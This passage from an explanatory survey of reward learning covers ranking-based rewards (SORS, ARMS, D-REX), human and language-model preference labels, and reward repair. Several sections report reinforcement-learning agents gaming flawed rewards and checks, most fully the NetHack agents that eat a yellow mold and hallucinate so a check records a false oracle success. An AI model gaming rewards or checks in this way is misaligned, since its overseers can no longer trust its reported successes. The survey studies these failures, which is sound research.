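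One possible remedy is to learn how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this, and in most of its simulated control tasks the resulting rewards produced better agents than plain Bradley–Terry rewards. Without noise, for example, the average return was 3,742 against 2,961 on Walker2d and 5,624 against 5,307 on HalfCheetah, though with wide margins of error. The plain method did better on Walker2d with moderate noise. A designer who has the true reward can calculate the strength of a preference directly, as the difference between the two returns.

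### Where the gain comes from

SORS gives its agent no information that the delayed-reward agent lacks. Both receive the same kind of observations and true rewards, and SORS derives every preference label from those rewards, so it must be making better use of them. Memarian and colleagues suggest two reasons. The reward network may pick out features of the state that a person writing a reward function would miss. SORS also assigns credit twice, first when it fits the reward function and again when the agent learns from it.

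Another, more mundane explanation is that the variation in delayed rewards acts as noise in SAC's training. SAC learns from single steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the delayed tasks, the reward depends on the previous 20 steps, but the state describes only the robot's current position and motion. The same state and action can therefore come with a reward of 0 at one moment and a large reward at another. The learned reward depends only on the current state and action, so it doesn't have this problem.

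If this is the main cause, ranking may not be essential. Reward redistribution methods also turn a delayed reward into step-by-step rewards, and some fit the size of the return instead of its rank. Memarian and colleagues compared SORS only with SAC, so their experiments can't show whether comparisons work better than these methods.

### Before the first success

All these explanations assume that some runs have higher returns than others, but in a sparse-reward task all returns tie until the first success. The fitting step then pushes all the scores toward the same value, and the learned reward contains no information about the goal. In the earlier task of 20 two-way choices, SORS would have no differences in return to learn from for roughly the first million attempts. Ranking can spread the credit for a reward over the steps that led to it, but the agent has to find that reward some other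 way.

The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple learning algorithm on a chain of positions. The agent starts with n₁ positions to its right, the side with the goal, and n₂ to its left. The thesis compares four versions of the algorithm, with and without a reward learned from the agent's own runs, each with and without an exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The last column below gives the cost for n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40.

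| Training reward | Steps needed to learn an optimal policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True reward only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| With learned reward | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| With exploration bonus | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| With both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The learned reward alone doesn't improve the lower bound. Once the bonus has led the agent to the goal, however, the learned reward reduces the training needed by a factor of at least 20. This reward is fitted to returns, not comparisons, but a ranking would have the same limitation because it also requires a first success.

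A small decoy reward can make SORS perform worse. The thesis also tested a version of SORS that adds the learned reward to the true one. On a chain with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0.01 at a decoy on the other side, this version could fail or settle on a poor policy. In another task, the agent had to pick up the one correct key out of ten before going to the goal, and it received 0.01 if it arrived with a wrong key. SORS did worse on this task than training on the true reward alone, averaged over 30 runs.

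Ranking seems especially vulnerable to decoys because it ignores how much two runs differ in reward. Until the agent finds the real goal, the runs that reach the decoy are the best stored runs, and a reward of 0.01 ranks above 0 just as a reward of 1 would. But this can't be the whole explanation, because two other learned rewards that don't use comparisons failed in the same way. The thesis attributes the failures to local optima, which the learned rewards reinforce. Its own method, which combines a learned reward with an exploration bonus, did best in these tasks.

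Even after the first success, there may be very few useful labels. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, compared SORS with their own method on FetchReach, where a robot arm gets −1 at every step until it reaches a target and 0 once it is there. Their method, which gives a reward to unrewarded steps that closely resemble the few rewarded ones, did better over three random seeds. They argue that methods such as SORS have too little to learn from when non-zero rewards are this scarce.

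### Several agents learning at once

When several agents share an environment, each agent's return depends on what the others do, so a good action can become bad when another agent changes its behaviour. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) extended SORS to this setting.

With several agents, there may be no single best policy, so the analysis uses *Nash equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. If all the agents except one keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent task. By the SORS theorem, a reward that orders all of that agent's trajectories in the same way as the true reward leaves its best responses unchanged. If this holds for every agent, whatever the others do, the Nash equilibria are also unchanged.

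The proof assumes that both the environment and the other agents are predictable. If another agent tosses a coin to decide whether to block a corridor, entering the corridor is a gamble, and relabelling the returns can reverse the best choice as before. In the experiments, the agents chose their actions partly at random, and each saw only the 11-by-11 area around itself. The theorem therefore motivates ARMS but doesn't guarantee that ARMS preserves the equilibria in practice.

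Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on path-finding. Agents move around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles on 30% of the squares, and each agent gets a new goal whenever it reaches the old one. A planner marks a path to the goal, and the agent earns 0.01 each time it steps onto a marked square. The researchers then delayed these rewards, usually by giving the agent the sum every 20 steps. All agents share one policy network and one reward network, which learns from comparisons of 16-step clips. Many of these clips are uninformative because no reward arrives during them. With a delay of 30 steps, this would be true of nearly half of all clips if they started at random moments.

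They compared ARMS with training on the delayed reward alone, and with adding a potential based on the distance to the goal. They ran each method with two versions of PPO: IPPO, in which the agents estimate values separately, and MAPPO, which uses a central value estimate during training. The results for IPPO, averaged over ten seeds, give the total of the original undelayed reward by the end of training:

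| Agents | Delay (steps) | Delayed reward alone | With distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 10 | 1,619 | 1,601 | 2,249 |
| 16 | 20 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 16 | 30 | 763 | 905 | 1,800 |
| 32 | 20 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The advantage of ARMS over training on the delayed reward alone grew from 39% at a delay of 10 steps to 136% at a delay of 30. When the reward arrived at every step, ARMS had no advantage. This fits the idea that the learned reward helps mainly by offsetting the delay. With MAPPO, the gains were clearest for 16 and 32 agents, and MAPPO without ARMS stayed fairly competitive at a delay of 10.

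But the ARMS agents in these experiments almost never reached their goals. With IPPO and 16 agents, the whole group reached about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps each. The agents had learned to step back and forth, because the environment rewarded them for stepping onto a marked square and didn't penalize them for leaving it. They could therefore collect a reward on every other step. Like the circling bicycle, they exploited a flaw in the reward, in this case the environment's own. ARMS reproduced the flaw because it ranked behaviour by that reward.

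Abboud and Gal think the learned reward also helped to keep the agents repeating similar behaviour. Early in training, agents often collide or block one another, so their trajectories are very similar. The reward network is trained only on this narrow range of behaviour, and the agents then train on its output and produce more of the same. To break this loop, they increased PPO's exploration coefficient, which encourages varied actions, from 0.023 to 0.35.

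This usually helped a lot. With IPPO, goals per episode rose from about 0.5 to 8 for 16 agents, and from about 2.6 to 30 for 32 agents. MAPPO improved by similar amounts with 16 and 32 agents, but with 8 agents it still reached only about one goal per episode. Even the best results were only about one goal per agent in 256 steps. Abboud and Gal report these figures only for ARMS, so we can't tell whether agents without it reached more goals or fewer.

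They compare all three methods on 50 new maps, using agents trained with the higher exploration coefficient. The ARMS agents generally collected reward faster and collided less. With 32 agents and IPPO, there were 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 with the delayed reward alone.

*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) gives better evidence that comparisons themselves can help. Its agents fight as a team in simulated StarCraft battles and learn only at the end whether they won or lost. The program compares finished battles by outcome, discards ties and fits a reward to the remaining comparisons. The full method, IMAP, also works out a separate reward for each agent. A simpler alternative fits an ordinary reward network to the same kind of comparisons and gives the whole team the same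 reward.

Even the simpler version beat MAPPO trained directly on the outcome in all nine scenarios, over five seeds and 10 million steps. In battles between two teams of ten from the Protoss faction, direct training won 0% of the time, the simpler version 21% and IMAP 34%. In easier five-against-five battles with the Terran faction, the figures were 32%, 38% and 47%. The agents must still have won a few battles during training, because if they had lost every one, all the pairs would have been ties and the program would have had nothing to fit.

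Bui and colleagues also compared IMAP with reward redistribution on three smaller battle tasks. IMAP had the best average on two, and TAR², a redistribution method, had the best on the third. On this evidence, ranking is competitive with redistribution but not clearly better. Bui and colleagues also point out that a reward can rank episodes well without matching the size of their true returns.

### Ranking by noise or by time

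A program can also rank behaviour without using the true reward if it has demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations may already contain successes, so this approach can help an agent that has never succeeded. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced one such method, T-REX, from which SORS took its fitting step. T-REX fits a reward to demonstrations that someone has already ranked. It still performed fairly well when the researchers deliberately put up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

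*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a person to rank demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a network to copy the demonstrator. It then makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, ranking runs with fewer random actions higher. For the Atari games, it used five noise levels, from 2% to 100% random actions, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX then fits a reward to these rankings and trains a new agent on it.

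The new agents beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, although Brown and colleagues report only the best of three training runs for each. In Breakout, the agent averaged 95 points, while the best demonstration scored 59. The largest gain, from 850 to about 22,500 in Q*bert, came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the agent scored −9.5, far below the demonstrator's average of 3.7.

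D-REX assumes that more noise always makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues found this roughly true on their nine tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that it may fail in more complex ones. Its method infers how skilled each demonstrator was and keeps updating its scoring model while the agent trains, because a fixed reward can mislead an agent in states the demonstrations never covered. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a one-step task in which every reward that best fits the rankings rates the truly best action far below the top-rated one. The example applies to both T-REX and D-REX.

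Runs of long tasks are also difficult to rank. *SPLASH!* (2025), which builds on D-REX, notes that T-REX learned poor rewards for long Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge. One run may show the agent fetching a key and another may show it crossing a room, and neither is obviously better. *VaDar* (2026) likewise notes that rewards fitted to whole trajectories are weak at scoring progress consistently over many stages and can require a lot of data.

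Video frames can also be ranked automatically by time, because later frames in a video of someone completing a task are usually closer to success than earlier ones. In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate how far apart in time two frames are, and use its estimates to reward a robot for progress at each step. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with sparse rewards from the Meta-World collection, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine after 200,000 interactions per task, and the method beat the hand-designed dense reward on both final success and sample efficiency. Unlike SORS, it uses videos that provide information about progress before the robot has earned any reward.

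## Asking people for comparisons when a reward already exists

An agent learns nothing from ranking runs by their true return until one run does better than the others. A person who watches two failed attempts to open a drawer can still see that the gripper touched the handle in one of them. People also notice things that the reward leaves out, such as the robot knocking a glass off the table while opening the drawer.

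Telling the agent that touching the handle is progress helps it learn the task it already has. This is shaping, and the designer can check whether it worked by comparing true returns. Objecting to the broken glass changes the task. The written reward is then no longer the true reward, because it omits something the designer wants. An agent that takes an extra second to avoid the glass may score worse on the written reward while doing the job better. The designer therefore needs another measure of success, such as a count of broken glasses or a blind human judgement of the results.

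Confusing these jobs can cause problems. If the designer puts the objection to broken glass into a potential, the optimal policies don't change and still break glass. If the designer adds a reward for touching the handle without using a potential, the agent may keep touching the handle and never open the drawer. A label records only which clip someone preferred, so labels for progress and labels for omitted aims look the same.

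Bradley Knox and Peter Stone faced this problem in the early 2010s, before comparisons became the usual form of feedback. In their TAMER+RL studies, they tested several ways of combining numerical human ratings with a task's own reward.

### How often people disagree with a written reward

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, measured how often a person's preferences agreed with a written reward for a drone flying repeated vertical loops. The reward increased with speed along a target circle and decreased for drifting out of the plane of the loop and for jerky commands. The person, who knew the task well from designing the reward, compared 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips and labeled 76 of them ties. On the other 924 pairs, the person and the reward agreed 561 times, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

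Merk and colleagues blame the written reward, arguing that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and look, and that these qualities are hard to express as a reward for each step. But they add that a viewer can't see how much energy the drone uses or how fast it rotates, and that the viewer's judgement depends on the camera angle.

We can't tell from the agreement figure whether the written reward or the person was wrong. They would agree on 61% of pairs if one were always right and the other were right 61% of the time. They would also agree on about 61% if each were right 73% of the time and their errors were independent, since 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61. The figure also depends on which pairs were compared. The program picked some pairs because its reward networks disagreed about them, which probably made close calls more common than in a random sample.

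If the written reward is taken as correct, nearly four in ten of these human labels are wrong, and a reward fitted to them may lead the agent away from the task. If the designer instead treats the person's judgement as the standard, they should first check how consistent it is by having the same person label some pairs twice and having someone else label them too. Merk and colleagues leave the comparison between annotators to future work, so the 60.7% figure reflects one person's view of one manoeuvre.

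The agent that learned from human labels and the agent that learned from the written reward both flew the loop, in simulation and on a real drone. Merk and colleagues let the annotator choose which version of the human-trained policy to fly, and they report no score that shows which agent flew better loops.

### Fitting a correction to a written reward

A designer who thinks the written reward is partly wrong doesn't have to throw it away. The alternative is to keep it fixed and learn a correction g, so that the agent trains on

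new reward = written reward + g.

The correction is a neural network trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, except that each clip's score is now the sum of the written reward and the correction. Unexpected labels again change the correction most, so labels have the most effect where the written reward is wrong. For example, if the written reward gives 5 to clip A and 3 to clip B, and the correction is still zero, the model gives B only a 12% chance of being chosen. A label for B then changes the correction far more than a label for A.

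The scale of the written reward now matters. If the designer multiplies that reward by 10, the gap between the clips becomes 20 instead of 2, and the correction has to be ten times as large to reverse the ranking.

In *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on five simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as pressing a button and opening a door. The fullest version of their written reward penalized the distance from the gripper to the object and the distance from the object to its target. A program supplied 10,000 labels over a million steps by comparing the hidden true rewards of pairs of clips. Averaged over training and the five tasks, the agents' success rate was 77.8%, compared with 64.4% for PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the whole reward from comparisons, and 89.0% for agents trained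 on the true reward. The advantage over PEBBLE grew when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels on the button task, agents with the correction finished at 97.3% and PEBBLE agents at 59%.

In these experiments, the written reward shapes learning and the comparisons define the task. The distance from gripper to object was the more useful written reward, giving 76.3% on its own, compared with 69.9% for the distance from object to target. Cao and colleagues conclude that a written reward helps most when it covers the first stage of a task, because the arm has to reach the object before it can do anything else.

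Part of the gain over PEBBLE comes from the written reward, which PEBBLE didn't get. On some tasks, agents learned quickly from the two distances without any comparisons. The comparisons mattered for unlocking a door, where agents trained on written rewards alone never got above 60% and agents with the correction reached 100%. On that task the method also recovered when the researchers reversed the sign of the written reward, although it then learned more slowly than PEBBLE. A consistently reversed reward still carries information, and the correction network can learn to undo the reversal because it receives the written reward as an input.

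Random errors in the labels reduced performance much more. When the researchers flipped 10% of the labels on the button task, the average success rate over training fell from 88.1% to 33.4% with the correction, and from 70.6% to 18.4% for PEBBLE. The drone annotator disagreed with the written reward on far more than 10% of pairs, but probably mostly on close ones, where a wrong label affects learning less than a random flip does.

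### When the written reward leads the agent astray

Apart from the reversed one, Cao and colleagues' written rewards all encouraged some part of the task. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from written rewards with serious flaws. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), works in rounds:

1. The agent trains on the current version of the reward.
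2. The program records runs by this agent and by a *reference policy*, which may be mediocre, such as one copied from a few demonstrations.
3. A labeller compares every run by the agent with every run by the reference policy.
4. The program refits the correction to all the labels collected so far.

PBRR also changes the loss. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction can either raise the score of the preferred run or lower the score of the other, and the ordinary loss has no preference between them. Write g(A) for the sum of the corrections over run A. PBRR minimizes

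preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred run)² over the other pairs.

The λ₁ term penalizes changes where the written reward already agrees with the labeller. The λ₂ term penalizes raising the reward for the preferred run, so the correction with the smallest penalty is to lower the reward for the behaviour that the labeller rejected. This suits reward hacking, which usually happens because the written reward is too high for some behaviour. Both penalties shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the labels can eventually outweigh them.

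Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks. A program generated the labels from a hidden true reward, with random errors that were most common when two runs were close in that reward.

| Task | What the agent learns from the written reward | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | To keep strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin | To save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
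| Controlling cars on a highway | To block the on-ramp so that traffic on the highway moves faster | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | To stand at a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, PBRR had a higher true return than every alternative on three of the four tasks, and it matched learning the reward from scratch on the highway task. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four. These are averages over only three random seeds, but the other methods were also less stable, and their returns often fell after they received more labels.

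The tomato task shows why the alternatives struggled. The true reward gives points only for the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 labels, the reward learned from scratch gave points for any visit, because the better runs had visited more tomatoes, so the agent went to one tomato and stayed there.

Cao and colleagues' method failed on the same task for another reason. Its agent headed for the sprinkler, so its runs differed mainly in how many of the three tomatoes along the way it watered. The labels could only raise the reward for those three, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. PBRR's reference policy supplied runs from other parts of the grid. PBRR also needed the new loss, because with the ordinary one it overvalued the few tomatoes that the reference policy had watered. The reference policy did not have to be good, since PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives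 with a randomly initialized one.

Before fitting a correction, a designer should watch an agent trained on the written reward alone. If the agent makes progress on the real task, comparisons between its runs may be enough. If it has found a loophole, the labeller also needs to see runs from another source.

Repair can still take a lot of labelling. The 6,241 labels in one pandemic round come from just 79 runs by each policy, but they would take one person five to nine hours at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who spent three to five seconds on each pair. Those contractors were comparing short clips of a robot, and comparing two complete histories of lockdowns would surely take longer.

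The hidden true reward also exposed failures that a designer might miss. On the insulin task, agents trained for longer than usual on the repaired reward eventually got worse, as measured by the true reward. A designer repairing a real reward has no true reward to check against, and would have to notice the decline in the patients' health.

All of these labels were simulated, as were those in Cao and colleagues' main experiments. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tests with people are essential, and cite earlier work in which preference-learning methods gave different results with human and simulated labels. To reduce the number of labels needed, they train the reward network, before collecting comparisons, to give the lowest possible reward to 50,000 steps of random behaviour. This significantly improved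 learning in 23 of 36 simulated experiments and significantly harmed it in none, and it worked in a study with 16 people. If the true reward is sparse, nearly all of those initial scores are correct, but the network also learns from them that partial progress is worth nothing, which the comparisons then have to correct.

### Adding human preferences to a reward that already works

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried the simplest way of combining the two rewards. Their agent, a simulated off-road robot, had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. It trained on

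written reward + λ × human reward,

with both rewards normalized and λ set to 0.1 or 0.2. The written reward was already dense. It paid for progress and for reaching the goal, and it penalized collisions, getting close to obstacles and rough control.

The human reward came from 350 comparisons of complete runs with the same start, goal and obstacles. Labellers also gave reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons, using the same internal features it used to compute the reward. Some versions also had a smoothing penalty on large rewards and on sudden changes in reward between consecutive steps.

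With the written reward alone, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of runs. The success rates with a human reward were as follows:

| Training of the human reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices and smoothing | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices, reasons and smoothing | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Ordinary comparisons therefore didn't improve success, and people didn't prefer the resulting behavior either. Three annotators compared matched runs without knowing which agent had produced each one. They chose the choices-only agents' runs 33% of the time at λ = 0.1 and 23% at λ = 0.2, compared with between 65% and 82% for the other versions.

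Reasons helped without smoothing. With smoothing, they raised success at the lower λ and reduced it at the higher one. Smoothing helped at both values of λ even though it adds no information from people, so much of the benefit may come from making the learned reward easier to train on. Small differences in the table mean little. In a separate comparison at λ = 0.2, Nayak and colleagues report 77.5% for the combined reward, while the version with reasons and smoothing has 73.3% in the table.

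This experiment mixes shaping with correction. The labellers cared about clearance and smoothness, which the written reward already covered, so their choices may mostly have changed the weight of those qualities. Nayak and colleagues report success, path length and clearance, but not the return on the written reward, so we can't tell whether the robot improved that return or gave up some of it for behaviour that people liked.

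### Using comparisons only to guide exploration

To keep labelling mistakes out of the reward, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, let comparisons affect only where the agent explores. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), applies to tasks in which the agent has to reach a particular state:

1. A person looks at two states that the agent has visited and picks the one closer to the goal.
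2. The program fits an estimated distance to the goal to these choices, using the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It selects a visited state at random, favouring short estimated distances. The agent travels there and then takes random actions for a while.
4. The policy learns by imitation from the recorded runs, treating each run as a correct example of how to reach the states that it actually reached.

The last step uses no human judgement. If the agent tried to reach the drawer handle and ended up at the table leg, the run is still a valid example of how to reach the table leg. Once exploration has brought the agent to the real goal, it has an example of how to reach that too.

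If a labeller wrongly thinks that a dead end in a maze is close to the exit, an agent that maximizes a reward fitted to this label may settle in the dead end. With HuGE, the agent wastes some trips there but never learns to treat the dead end as the goal. HuGE also gives further protection by selecting states at random, with probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance), where α controls how strongly the estimates affect the selection. With α = 1 and three states at estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%, so the agent will sometimes start from the state with the largest estimated distance.

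Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE with simulated labels on six navigation and manipulation tasks. It learned faster than novelty-based exploration and did better than using the same kind of comparisons as a reward. When errors were added to the labels, the agent needed more steps but still learned the task. They then recruited 109 people in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels for a simulated kitchen task, usually about 30 each in under two minutes. The agent did better with these labels than with simulated ones, perhaps because people considered things that the simple rule behind the simulated labels left out.

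With HuGE, a real robot arm also learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 labels over 6 hours. Both policies first learned from five demonstrations.

Bad labels can't change the goal, but they can delay the agent so long that it runs out of time to reach it. And because human judgement never enters the policy's training objective, HuGE can't teach the policy an aim that the goal leaves out. A person could steer the robot's exploration away from the glass, but nothing in step 4 would teach the robot that breaking the glass is bad.

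LOPE, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, separates the task reward from the preferences less strictly. It alternates between two policy updates. One increases the return on the task's sparse reward, and the other moves the policy towards visiting the same states as the eight runs the labeller has judged best so far. LOPE has no separate reward network for the policy to exploit, but the preferred runs change the policy directly.

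In a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and find a treasure, LOPE never found the treasure without its preference update. It did find the treasure without its update on the sparse reward, but learned slowly. LOPE also outperformed PEBBLE on a maze for a four-legged robot, where PEBBLE never earned any reward. Part of that advantage may come from the preference labels, which Wang and colleagues generated with rules that favoured runs passing chosen points on the way to the goal. LOPE compares each new run with all eight stored ones, so a batch of 20 runs could require 160 comparisons, which a person would struggle to supply.

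Labelling mistakes also matter more than in HuGE's design, because the policy learns to imitate the wrongly preferred runs. When Wang and colleagues mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferred runs in the grid world, the agent did worse than with correct labels.

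## Asking language models for comparisons: the NetHack experiments

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and the labeller has to know the task well enough to recognize progress. Large language models can label far more quickly, and their training data may include text about the task. Several research groups have tested them as labellers on NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that players have written about at length.

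### NetHack and its rewards

To win NetHack, a player must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, fetch an object from the bottom and escape the way they came. The game generates its levels at random, so players can't memorize a route. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), players often take years to win for the first time, even if they consult the NetHack wiki.

Researchers train agents in the NetHack Learning Environment, which offers several tasks, each with its own true reward. In the score task, the reward at each step is the change in the agent's game score. These rewards are fairly frequent but can be misleading. For example, an agent can gain points by hurrying down the stairs, where it soon meets monsters it is too weak to fight. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) warns that the score doesn't always reflect progress towards winning, and measures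 that progress on a separate scale based on human games.

The other tasks have sparse rewards. Depending on the task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level, or for finding the oracle, a character who lives several levels down in one branch of the dungeon.

### Turning game messages into a reward

On 10% to 20% of its screens, NetHack displays a short message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages to build a learned reward in three phases:

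1. A language model compares pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the one that shows more progress, or neither.
2. A neural network learns to score messages from these choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Each "clip" is a single moment of the game.
3. The agent trains on a weighted sum of the learned reward and the true reward. If the true reward has a weight of zero, the agent trains on the learned reward alone.

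The labeller was Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Its input didn't include the map or the agent's actions, so it didn't need to understand the controls. The prompt asked it to describe what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages and then choose. The prompt also told it to prefer agents that raise their score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs.

The model labelled 500,000 pairs. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, labelling them would have taken one person 400 to 700 hours. Some of the model's reasoning was faulty. In one example, it preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone", which appears when the player walks into a wall. The choice was sensible, but its explanation was that the stairs might lead deeper, although the message described a staircase going up.

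Before training the agent, Klissarov and colleagues rescaled the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and then changed them in two ways. If a message's score is r and the agent has now seen that message N times in the current episode, it receives

r / N³ if r is at least the median score, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold removes noise from labelling mistakes among the less promising messages, but it also discards some useful information. Messages about kicking the player's own kitten had some of the lowest scores, yet the agent receives 0 for them, as it does for any other message below the median.

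Dividing by N³ stops the agent from collecting the same reward over and over, as the bicycle agent did by riding in circles. A message gives an eighth of its original reward the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time, so even endless repetition adds up to only about 1.2 times the first reward. When the researchers removed this division, the agent got stuck in loops. The language model had favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, which is good advice for a human player, but the score task didn't include the actions needed to use them.

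The learned reward isn't a potential, so adding it could change which policies are optimal. In the sparse tasks, however, the weights made the true reward much more important. Reaching the goal added 500 to the weighted sum, while a message one standard deviation above average added 0.1 the first time it appeared. In the score task, the two rewards had equal weights.

### What the agents gained

On the score task, averaged over ten runs, agents trained only on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both scored higher still. Giving the score a larger weight than the learned reward lowered the final score, until the agents did no better than those trained on the score alone.

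Klissarov and colleagues think the learned reward helps because it reflects what will be useful later. Opening a door earns no points, but the language model favours it because there may be something behind the door. The learned reward therefore acts somewhat like an estimate of a state's value, and such an estimate makes a good potential.

The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. Those trained on the score descended quickly and took whatever gold they could find. Those trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards went deeper than those trained on the learned reward alone and died somewhat sooner, but they were better prepared to fight when they got there.

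The learned reward also changed how agents treated the pet that accompanies the player. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, compared with about 33% for agents trained only on the learned reward, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

Some of the improvement came from the person who wrote the prompt, much as the contractors' instructions had helped the four-legged robot to run. Agents still did well without the sentence about monsters, gold and stairs, but including it raised their scores significantly. The comparisons also mattered. Agents that received the same reward for every message weren't competitive with Motif.

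Motif had mixed results on the sparse tasks. On the easiest one, reaching the second level, it learned faster than *random network distillation*, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar states. But the agents with the novelty bonus ended with a higher success rate, probably because one staircase is close enough to find by general exploration. On the third- and fourth-level tasks, neither agents with that bonus nor agents trained on the true reward alone ever succeeded. Motif made progress on both tasks even without the true reward, and more with it. Some other novelty bonuses also helped on the fourth-level task when combined with the true reward.

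In these tasks, Motif had the advantage of recorded games from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps, which a designer may not have. The records contained no rewards, but they included messages from parts of the game that an untrained agent would rarely reach. Motif was fairly robust to weaker records. Its performance barely fell when the researchers kept only episodes that scored below 700, which left about 100,000 pairs, but it collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400, which left only a few tens of thousands.

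### The hallucinated oracle

Agents trained on Motif's learned reward and the true reward together succeeded at the oracle task about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues watched them play and found that they almost never left the first level. The success rate had seemed to be Motif's most impressive result because earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

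The agents had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of steps, for a monster called a yellow mold. They killed it and ate its corpse, which made them hallucinate. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other, randomly chosen characters. The agents then found another monster and stayed next to it without attacking, even if it attacked them. If they survived long enough, the monster would eventually look like the oracle. The environment checked only whether a character next to the agent looked like the oracle, so it recorded a success and gave the reward.

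The learned reward probably helped the agents discover this trick. It rewarded them for killing monsters, and its highest-scoring messages included prompts to eat a corpse. It also encouraged behaviour that kept them alive long enough to meet a yellow mold. Once an agent had received the 500 for a false success, it had a strong incentive to repeat the behaviour.

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which two rewards that separately lead to acceptable behaviour lead to unacceptable behaviour when the agent trains on their sum. As evidence, they note that agents trained on the true reward alone did not learn the trick.

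Rewording the prompt also removed the trick. The new prompt meant almost the same as the old one, but it asked the model to comment on its uncertainty and to choose the message most likely to show "improvement". Agents trained with the resulting reward learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The two prompts led to similar results on the score task. A designer therefore couldn't have told from reading the prompts which one would lead to the trick.

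The name "misalignment by composition" overstates the role of the combination. The flaw was in the environment's check, which would have rewarded any agent that found the trick. Agents trained on the true reward alone made no meaningful progress on this task, so the fact that they didn't cheat is little evidence that the reward was safe. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which gives the success rate as 40%, similarly describes the case as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a more competent agent. It warns that better exploration can expose loopholes that weaker methods never reached.

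The learned reward still influenced whether the agents found the trick or the intended solution first. Turning it into a potential would have made it safer, but the check would still have rewarded a false success as much as a real one. The success rate couldn't reveal the problem either, because it relied on the same check.

Klissarov and colleagues then corrected the check so that a success counted only if the agent wasn't hallucinating. Motif still found the oracle in some games, but less often. With the learned reward alone, it did only slightly better than the other methods. The researchers suggest that telling the language model in the prompt which branch of the dungeon contains the oracle could help.

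### Labelling while the agent plays

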